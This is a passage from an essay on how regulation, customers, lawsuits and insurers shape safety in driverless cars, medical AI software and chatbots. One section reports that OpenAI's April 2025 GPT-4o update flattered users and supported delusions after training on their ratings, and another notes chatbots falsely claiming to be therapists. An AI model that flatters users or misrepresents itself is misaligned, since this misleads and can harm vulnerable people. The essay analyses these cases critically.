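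ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a learned system can fail without malfunctioning. A camera system that mistakes a white truck for the sky may be working as its designers intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such limitations, but it can't supply an agreed failure rate for a neural network.

### Driverless taxis and the Cruise suspension

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and putting driverless cars into public service. Companies also need a second agency's approval to carry passengers. A driver-assistance system can use similar cameras and neural networks to steer, brake and change lanes on the same streets, but it needs none of these permits because the law treats the person at the wheel as the driver. A 2021 federal order required companies to report crashes involving either kind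 of system, with a lower reporting threshold for driverless cars.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said Cruise hadn't initially disclosed the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the full video for regulators over a poor internet connection but hadn't pointed out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false crash report with federal authorities.

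After the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. General Motors ended its funding for the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved the technical work to driver assistance. It blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension may be only part of the explanation.

The permits let California stop a company within weeks, without waiting for a trial. But they hadn't kept the faulty software off the road. Less than two months before the accident, the state had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

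### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, reached 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Detailed comparisons with human drivers cover fewer miles. In the first, Kusano and colleagues compared the rate of crashes Waymo had reported under the federal order over 7.1 million miles with the rate for human drivers. They corrected for vehicle type, road type, and crashes that people never report. Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury and 55% lower for police-recorded crashes.

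*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on crashes of automated driving systems, describes how the same researchers later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The biggest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims were also lower. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than average drivers in the same areas would have had. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

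Waymo's own staff did much of this research. The results also depend on the correction for unreported human crashes, since people often settle minor damage privately, while Waymo has to report it. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles.

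Even so, errors in the method alone are unlikely to explain reductions this large, which are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where they operate. The reductions are much weaker evidence that the permits made Waymo careful, because Cruise held the same kinds of permit.

### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, a man in Florida was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which relayed reporting by Electrek.

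Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the total from about $243 million to about $172 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems had stalled in Florida's senate in March, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

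The verdict shows that a company can't always avoid blame by making the driver legally responsible. But it came more than six years after the crash, and a court may still reduce or reverse it. Responsibility is also open to dispute in each new case, whereas the operator of a driverless taxi has no driver to blame. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, after a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator.

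Tesla has benefited from describing its product differently to buyers and regulators. It sold its most advanced driver-assistance package as "Full Self-Driving", but its lawyers told California's DMV in late 2020 that the version for city streets still needed a supervising driver and so was not an autonomous vehicle under the state's rules. Buyers have since sued over the marketing. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla wants an appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that nothing shows they all saw the disputed statement.

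Uber tried a similar argument in 2016, when it began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It said the cars weren't autonomous because an employee was monitoring them. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there while the employee at the wheel was looking at a phone. A California permit might not have prevented the accident, since it would have allowed testing with the same kind of supervision.

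### When software becomes a medical device

For medical software in the United States, the legal line depends mainly on intended use, meaning what the maker offers the product for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer this from more than the official label. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that even low-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its advertising mentions a disease or one of its functions suggests clinical decision-making.

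A company whose software is a device usually has three routes to market:

- **510(k) clearance:** the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.
- **De Novo:** the company shows that a new type of device with low or moderate risk is safe and effective.
- **Premarket approval:** the company provides the strongest evidence, usually including clinical trials, for a high-risk device.

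Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the easiest route, 510(k). In the second quarter of 2026, 84 of the 86 AI devices the FDA authorized went through 510(k) and the other two through De Novo, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The FDA's list of authorized AI devices had grown to 1,614 by September, from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The agency cautions that the list is incomplete.

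For most AI medical devices, the FDA checks whether the software does its stated task about as well as an earlier product, which doesn't establish whether patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. Only three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The search may have missed some studies, and software that merely measures an organ faster doesn't need a trial of whether patients live longer.

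The FDA can also approve some changes in advance, which aviation regulators still have no way to do for neural networks. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Suppose a company wants to retrain a program that finds broken bones so that it works with a new X-ray machine. The plan might require the new version to find at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of images. If it does, the company can release it without another application, but it would need one to make the program look for tumors as well.

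Such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They are still unusual. Innolitics found them mentioned in 12 of the quarter's 86 records.

### Where the FDA drew the line in 2026

Since 2016, the US legal definition of a medical device has excluded some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software can't analyze medical images or continuous signals. It must also work with ordinary medical information, support a professional's decisions, and explain its advice well enough for the professional to judge it independently. Software for patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to patient software that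 meets the definition of a device.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed how it applies these criteria. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the new guidance with the 2022 version. Previously, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, though it can withdraw this leniency later.

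Small differences can determine whether a product needs FDA authorization. Under the new policy, a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test doesn't need it, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours does. The distinction makes some sense, because a doctor with less time is more likely to trust the number without checking it. But the FDA didn't specify how far ahead a program must predict to avoid needing authorization.

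The FDA changed its position on wearable devices more sharply. It had warned WHOOP that its wristband for estimating blood pressure was a medical device regardless of what the company called it, because blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing disease. Under the new guidance, such a device can count as a general wellness product if, among other conditions, it is non-invasive, its maker intends it only for wellness, and it doesn't guide medical treatment.

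One of the conditions may make products less safe. A wellness device can suggest that the wearer see a doctor, but it can't call the reading abnormal. Someone with dangerously high blood pressure could therefore get a vaguer warning from a wellness device than the same sensor could give in a product subject to FDA review. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse consumers, and they wonder whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. The day after issuing the guidance, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, 2026).

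### Health advice from chatbots

General chatbots answer medical questions every day, but MedTech Dive reports that they don't currently fall under the FDA's authority. In one survey, nearly a quarter of language-model users had used a model for mental health, and some commercial chatbots have falsely claimed to be therapists. A small company that sells a chatbot to treat depression may need FDA authorization, while the developer of a general chatbot does not, even if far more depressed people confide in it. The main outside pressure on that developer comes from lawsuits.

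Companies closer to medicine also avoid FDA regulation when they can. In 2024, Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personal wellness recommendations. The company said this required no submission to the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who works with such companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. Many companies are waiting for clearer rules because they don't want to be the test case.

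At least one company has obtained FDA clearance. In June 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first medical software that uses language models to talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Yet MedTech Dive later quoted a government spokesperson who said the FDA hadn't authorized any device with generative AI. Perhaps the FDA regards UpDoc's language model as a way to communicate, while other software controls the medical decisions. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* quotes a description of the clearance as a "cage built around" the model. If that is right, UpDoc obtained clearance partly by limiting what the model could do, which improves safety as well as being a convenient way to describe the product.

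The FDA asked for comments in August on how to regulate generative AI and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Under the agency's proposals, a device's maker would have to evaluate the finished product, while the developer of the underlying language model could choose whether to give the agency confidential information about the model. As in aviation, this review would give the model's developer little reason to change how the model responds to people who don't use the device.

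### Do developers make safer products or choose safer descriptions?

The four pairs below show how much depends on where a legislator or regulator puts the line.

| Outside the gate | Inside the gate | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance on city streets | Driverless taxi | Whether a person must supervise |
| Score for a patient's future heart risk | Score for the next 24 hours | How soon the doctor must act |
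| Wristband that estimates blood pressure for fitness | The same wristband for diagnosing hypertension | What the maker claims |
| General chatbot that people ask about depression | Chatbot that a company sells to treat depression | What the maker claims |

Staying outside the legal line can reduce risk. A supervising driver will prevent some crashes, and a doctor with a week to think can question a strange score. But the makers of the wristband and the chatbot can stay outside it by changing their claims, without changing the product or how people use it.

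Law firms openly help companies change both their products and how they describe them. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises makers of wellness products to check that their marketing doesn't refer to specific diseases and that the design and intended use fit the exempt category. A company that follows this ordinary legal advice may drop a risky feature, or it may just rewrite its website.

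Nobody appears to have counted how often companies seek authorization and how often they avoid it. Levy Friedman's remark is one lawyer's impression, and people who consult such lawyers may be unusually keen to avoid regulation. The 1,614 authorized devices show that many companies do seek authorization. But most of those devices analyze medical images, and such software can't qualify for the decision-support exemption no matter how its maker describes it. Developers of language models have more choice, since the same model can summarize a doctor's notes, coach a dieter or suggest a diagnosis. Avoidance is therefore likely to be most common for general-purpose models. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health, which would remove the incentive to avoid regulation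 through careful wording.

Research on medical agents gives some idea of what people build when no regulator is involved. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 papers on agents based on language models. Only three fully showed safety guardrails, which the reviewers defined as several layers of protection with automatic detection, tests against attacks and quick repairs. About 98% had no way to detect and correct a decline in performance as patients or medical practice changed. These are research systems, and someone testing whether an agent can read a medical record may reasonably leave the safeguards for later. The figures don't measure the safety of commercial products, but they suggest that safeguards are extra work that people don't do unless someone asks for it.

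### What delay costs patients and passengers

A rule that keeps a product off the market can also hurt people the product would have helped. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers and developers of general-purpose models, who would profit from lighter rules, but the harm from delay is real. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, a city without driverless cars has injuries each year that the cars would have prevented.

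Whether a year-long approval process for driverless cars prevents more crashes than it causes depends partly on how many of the systems it reviews are bad. In an invented example, human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles, a good driverless system has 0.6, and a bad one has six. A company wants to replace 50 million miles of human driving a year. Delaying a good system by a year causes 120 extra injury crashes, and keeping a bad one off the road for that year prevents 150. If the process catches every bad system, it prevents more crashes than it causes only when more than about 44% of the systems are bad.

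Now suppose, without the gate, the regulator would notice a bad system after two months and stop it. The bad system would then cause only 25 extra crashes, and the gate would be worthwhile only if more than 80% of systems were bad. Early release therefore makes most sense when failures are quick to spot and easy to stop. This is often true of car crashes but often not of bad medical advice, because a patient who gets sicker after talking to a chatbot might have gotten sicker anyway, and perhaps nobody will report the conversation.

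Regulators can reduce the burden of delay by letting companies release products in stages. California's permits let companies test with safety drivers before removing them. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes a similar approach in medicine. Up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas, including depression and anxiety, may offer devices before authorization while collecting data on how patients fare. A clinician must supervise the treatment, the device must not pose a serious risk, and the FDA expects the manufacturer to apply for authorization eventually. The agency is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty about generative AI before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That exchange protects patients only if someone collects reports of harm and can withdraw the product quickly, as California did with Cruise. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist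 at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well after hospitals start using them.

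## Do paying customers make developers invest in safety?

Most general-purpose models reach customers without prior approval, so safety depends partly on whether those customers insist on it. A deployer that expects to lose money from an AI system's mistakes should prefer a safer model, and the developer may be able to charge more for one. Tsoy uses an economic model to estimate how much the developer would then invest in safety. In it, one developer sells a language model to several competing firms, and all of them care only about profit.

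### How safety can pay

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Safety training makes such accidents rarer and so lowers the agency's cost for each unit it sells:

*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety training data. With perfect training, the cost would fall to *a*, which includes ordinary production costs. The extra cost of accidents is *b* when *n* is 1, and *β* determines how quickly that extra cost falls as *n* grows.

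Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.5, in units where no customer would pay more than 1. Raising *n* from 1 to 4 units of data halves the accident cost from 0.2 to 0.1, so the total falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Halving the accident cost again would mean raising *n* to 16, so each halving takes more data than the last.

The companies act in a fixed order, and each anticipates what the others will do next:

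1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

A firm's own data are more relevant to its product but help only that firm, while the developer's training helps every firm that uses the model. When the developer does more, the firms do less, but their combined effort never falls.

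### Why competing firms overspend

Imagine two travel agencies whose services are partial substitutes, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Tsoy's model, the amount each agency sells per customer is

*q* = (1.5 − 2 × its own cost + 0.5 × its rival's cost) / 3.75

and its profit per customer is the square of that amount. The table shows what happens when the agencies raise *n* from 1 to 4. It leaves out the developer's fees and the cost of the training itself.

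| Who adds the training | First agency's profit | Second agency's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Only the first | 0.064 | 0.035 |

Now suppose the training costs each agency 0.020 per customer. The first agency gains about 0.024 from training if its rival doesn't train and 0.023 if its rival does. Both gains exceed the cost, so it trains either way, and so does the second agency for the same reason. Each ends up with 0.038 after paying for the training, less than the 0.040 it would have earned if neither had trained. Part of each agency's gain comes from taking sales from the other, and that part disappears when both train.

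This is why Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than is best for their joint profit. In the agencies' case, the price falls from 0.70 to 0.64, and customers gain more than the agencies lose. In Tsoy's formulas, firms can invest too much even when customers' gains are counted, but at this level of substitutability that takes at least eight competitors.

More competition can also reduce total investment in safety, unless there are enough firms to make the developer's own training worthwhile. As a market becomes more crowded, each firm sells less, so it has less to gain from lowering its costs.

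### Why the developer may underspend

The developer has one advantage over the firms, because a single round of training makes its model safer for every customer. But it pays for the training before negotiating fees, and it can't charge each firm for the full benefit.

Suppose extra training would cost the developer $6 million and save ten firms $1 million each. If the developer and the firms have equal bargaining power, they split each saving equally, so the developer's fees rise by only $5 million in total and it doesn't do the training. The firms would be better off paying the whole $6 million together and keeping the other $4 million, but each negotiates alone, and no firm wants to pay for something its rivals will get too.

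Tsoy considers several remedies. A regulator could subsidize the developer's training or require a minimum level of it. A moderate minimum can raise the industry's total profit. The developer could also charge firms a flat subscription, which works better than charging for each word the model processes because it doesn't discourage use and lets the developer collect more of the value of safety.

Moving existing accident costs from the firms to the developer would change nothing in this model, because the developer would recover them through higher fees. New penalties for the developer can increase investment, but only if training can prevent most of the penalized accidents.

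Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and focuses on smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data. In the main version, only the firms bear accident costs, so *b* measures only a firm's own losses from an accident. If nobody traces the stranger's leaked address to the online shop, the leak adds nothing to *b*, and neither the shop nor the developer earns anything by preventing it.

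Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI model less useful, and that the firms buying it know how much safety training it has had. Real buyers usually don't know this, so the developer's incentive to invest in safety is weaker than Tsoy's analysis implies.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A regulator might try to make up for weak customer pressure by setting a minimum safety standard for deployers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that this can reduce safety. Their simplest model has one developer and one specialist, a company that adapts the developer's model for a particular use. The two first agree how to share revenue, then the developer chooses how safe to make its model, and then the specialist can make it safer. Revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's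 cost is the square of the safety it adds.

The table follows their example, assuming the two companies share revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

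If the rule sets a minimum safety level of 0.49, the developer knows that the specialist must bring the product up to that level or leave the market. The specialist can still make a tiny profit by complying, so the developer spends nothing on safety and leaves the specialist to meet the minimum alone. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been without the rule, and the specialist loses almost all its profit.

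As the last row shows, strong rules for both companies can leave both better off. Without a rule, the two might agree to do extra safety work, but the specialist acts last and would profit by doing less than it promised. With a rule, the other company can rely on that promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry, as Microsoft did with facial recognition.

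Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy doesn't find that weak rules backfire, and attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiation probably matters a great deal. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares before the developer does any work, so the developer gets nothing for saving the specialist money. In Tsoy's, they negotiate afterwards, and a firm that has to do more safety work itself will pay the developer less. Tsoy's timing seems closer to how most companies buy access to a general-purpose model, since they usually sign up after the developer has trained it.

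The risk of backfiring is still worth taking seriously in regulated industries. The FDA has proposed leaving it to device makers to evaluate products built on language models. If it does, the models' developers may see less reason to fix mistakes themselves.

### What business customers ask for

Before signing a contract with a software supplier, a large company often sends a security questionnaire, typically with questions about how the supplier encrypts data, which employees can see it, and whether intruders have ever stolen any. Many buyers also request a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines the supplier's controls over areas such as security and privacy. Buyers of AI products now also ask whether the developer will train its models on their data, and the major American developers promise business customers that they won't by default. Some buyers also require the supplier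 to carry insurance.

These demands give suppliers a commercial reason to invest in some safety properties, because a supplier that can't answer the questions may lose the sale. Someone outside the company has also checked at least part of the answers. Buyers insist on security and privacy because they would suffer if the supplier lost their data.

But this kind of check mostly covers the developer's organization. The online shop can learn from a SOC 2 report whether the developer restricts which of its employees can read stored conversations, but not how often a fraudster could persuade the customer-service agent to reveal someone's address. To find that out, the shop would have to test the agent, and many of the product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had no formal way to do so.

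Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that safety helps the company sell to businesses. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Fortune. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Buyers also benefit from trust and reliability themselves. A bank that wants a model to give its staff correct answers may have no view on whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon.

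Anthropic's sales offer some support for his claim. In April 2026, the company passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to figures from the payments company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic has long presented itself as the more cautious developer. But businesses may have chosen Claude because it writes good software, and sales figures alone can't show how much Anthropic's reputation for safety mattered.

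The same article described customers who were unhappy about the cost. Matt Rogers, who runs the household-technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said that some open models were just as good. He may have been thinking only of performance, in which case he wasn't giving the original developer any credit for its safety work. In Tsoy's model, a firm that switches to an open model generally gets less safety training in total, because no developer is improving that model on behalf of all its customers.

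Business customers also worry about political trouble. Anthropic warned in its share-sale prospectus that a dispute with the US military could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). These steps would protect customers from the consequences of the dispute but wouldn't necessarily make the model safer.

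Prices would provide better evidence. A developer could offer the same model with and without an additional safeguard, such as a second system that checks an agent's actions, and see how much more businesses would pay for it. Until someone publishes such figures, the case that businesses pay for safety beyond security, privacy and reliability rests mainly on what sellers say. The interviews with Swedish software companies also raise doubts, since they showed no sign that companies selling to businesses dropped fewer quality requirements.

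### When the customer is a government

Governments can make safety a condition of purchase. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. Agencies had to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their likely effects and monitor them afterwards. A system was high-impact if its output was the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Contracts had to bar suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent.

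These rules resemble an approval gate, since an agency isn't supposed to use a high-impact system that hasn't met them. But the agency that wants the system also decides whether it meets them, and its chief AI officer can waive them for a particular use. The memoranda don't cover national security systems, where the most public dispute between an AI developer and a government customer arose.

That dispute was about limits on how the Department of Defense could use Claude. In fall 2025, the department wanted to add Claude to its internal platform GenAI.mil, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. The department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

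In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put similar wording into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. In March the department declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump had already directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, Nolan reports.

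Two courts have disagreed about how far the government could go. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing them. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Claude because of its terms. Under her ruling, the government could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or tell military contractors to stop unrelated business with it.

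In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a law on the security of government purchasing. By two votes to one, the judges found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

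The military had a serious argument that a commander who relies on an AI system needs to know it won't refuse an order in the middle of an operation, when a refusal could cost lives. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Many people would also say that elected officials, not a company's managers, should decide what the armed forces may do.

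Anthropic's limits, however, mainly protected people outside the contract, such as Americans whom the government might watch. The department would have gained by removing the limits, and any misuse would have harmed others. A buyer in that position pushes against safety however much it pays, even if it cares a great deal about security and reliability. The appeals court accepted that a safeguard for outsiders could count as a reliability defect for the customer.

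Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer, which is good evidence of conviction because outside pressure favored dropping them. Other developers may respond differently. A "lawful use" clause in every contract favors suppliers willing to accept it, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that the appeals ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disagreements with the department. If they also say less about the terms they accept, the public may not learn which safeguards they gave up.

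### The flattering ChatGPT update

Consumers have more to lose from some failures than a business or an army does. They talk to chatbots about their health, relationships and fears, and a bad answer often hurts them first. A developer that wants to keep them as customers has a reason to avoid harming them, but they can like a product that is unsafe. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had liked in trials and that turned out to be unsafe.

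The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described reports that it had supported delusions.

Part of the cause was a change in training. Developers improve a chatbot by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

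The tests before release also relied heavily on what users liked. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. Managers gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

A user trial can easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose an update pleases nearly everyone but strengthens a dangerous belief in one user out of 1,000. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so such an update could harm 500,000 of them. A trial with 10,000 people would include about ten affected users, and some of them might click thumbs-up because the answer told them what they wanted to hear.

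OpenAI acted quickly once the update was public. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the problem, and began restoring the old version on Monday. By then, users had posted many examples of the model's absurd praise, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story. OpenAI's own monitoring may have been enough to reveal the problem, but the publicity made it hard to ignore.

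The complaints also led OpenAI to promise changes in how it releases models. The table compares its process before the update with those promises, using the five signs that a setting forces a safety property.

| Sign | Before the update | After the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| In writing | OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior discouraged sycophancy | No change |
| Measurable threshold | No test for it before launch | A test, but no stated pass mark |
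| Budget | Research on related problems, outside the launch process | Work on tests within the launch process |
| Failure stops a release | No | Yes, even if users like the update in trials |
| Outside check | None | None, though some users may try updates early |

This is a large improvement for a few days of public pressure. But managers can still decide what counts as failure, and can drop the commitment if it becomes inconvenient. The problem was also unusually easy for the public to notice, because anyone could post a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible business idea. By contrast, a user whose data leaked, or who got a plausible but wrong answer to a medical question, might never find out.

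### When users want the risk back

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and many charge a monthly subscription. Their makers earn money when users grow attached enough to keep coming back. A safeguard that encouraged lonely users to spend less time with the app might help them but reduce revenue, so developers can have a financial reason not to add it.

Users may also fight to restore a feature that a company has removed as too risky. In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the danger to children. Around the same time, the company stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a partner. In March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. These customers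 were adults who knew what they wanted, and the company could reasonably treat them differently from children, but they pressed for fewer restrictions.

OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, four months after it withdrew the flattering update. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model was colder. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. This was not the version it had withdrawn in April, and people had good reasons to miss it, including its writing style and their familiarity with it. But some of the strongest objections came from users who had become emotionally attached to the model, and OpenAI had named emotional over-reliance as a safety concern in May.

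## Do lawsuits and insurers make developers invest in safety?

Since 2024, families have sued the makers of Character.AI and ChatGPT over suicides and self-harm, and state governments have begun to sue too. In Shavell's theory, fear of such suits makes a company take more care, provided victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay. Insurers pay many claims on companies' behalf, so they also have a reason to demand safety.

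### What a claimant has to prove

In the United States, a person who sues over harm from an AI system can bring as many as three kinds of claim, often in the same lawsuit.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove, besides the harm | Where an AI case can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the harm | Developers have no settled standard of care |
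| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | The court may decide that software isn't a product, or that the design wasn't defective |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity caused the harm | The court may decide that the activity isn't dangerous enough |

Lawyers often call product liability strict too, because the claimant doesn't have to show how the company behaved. But many US courts ask whether a safer design was practical, which is close to asking whether the company was careless.

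All three claims require proof of causation, and with AI the developer and the deployer can blame each other. Suppose the stranger whose address leaked from the online shop sues both companies. The shop says it relied on the developer's model. The developer says the shop wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the customer database. Both may be partly right, and the stranger can't tell without seeing their internal records.

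Liability is harder to assign when AI agents act on their own. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can say he asked for nothing illegal, the developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the software. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts treat an agent's safeguards as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. A developer that left out safeguards would then face a greater risk of being held liable.

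The suicide cases raise a different question about causation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. But his parents have a record of the conversations, while victims of data leaks usually have nothing comparable.

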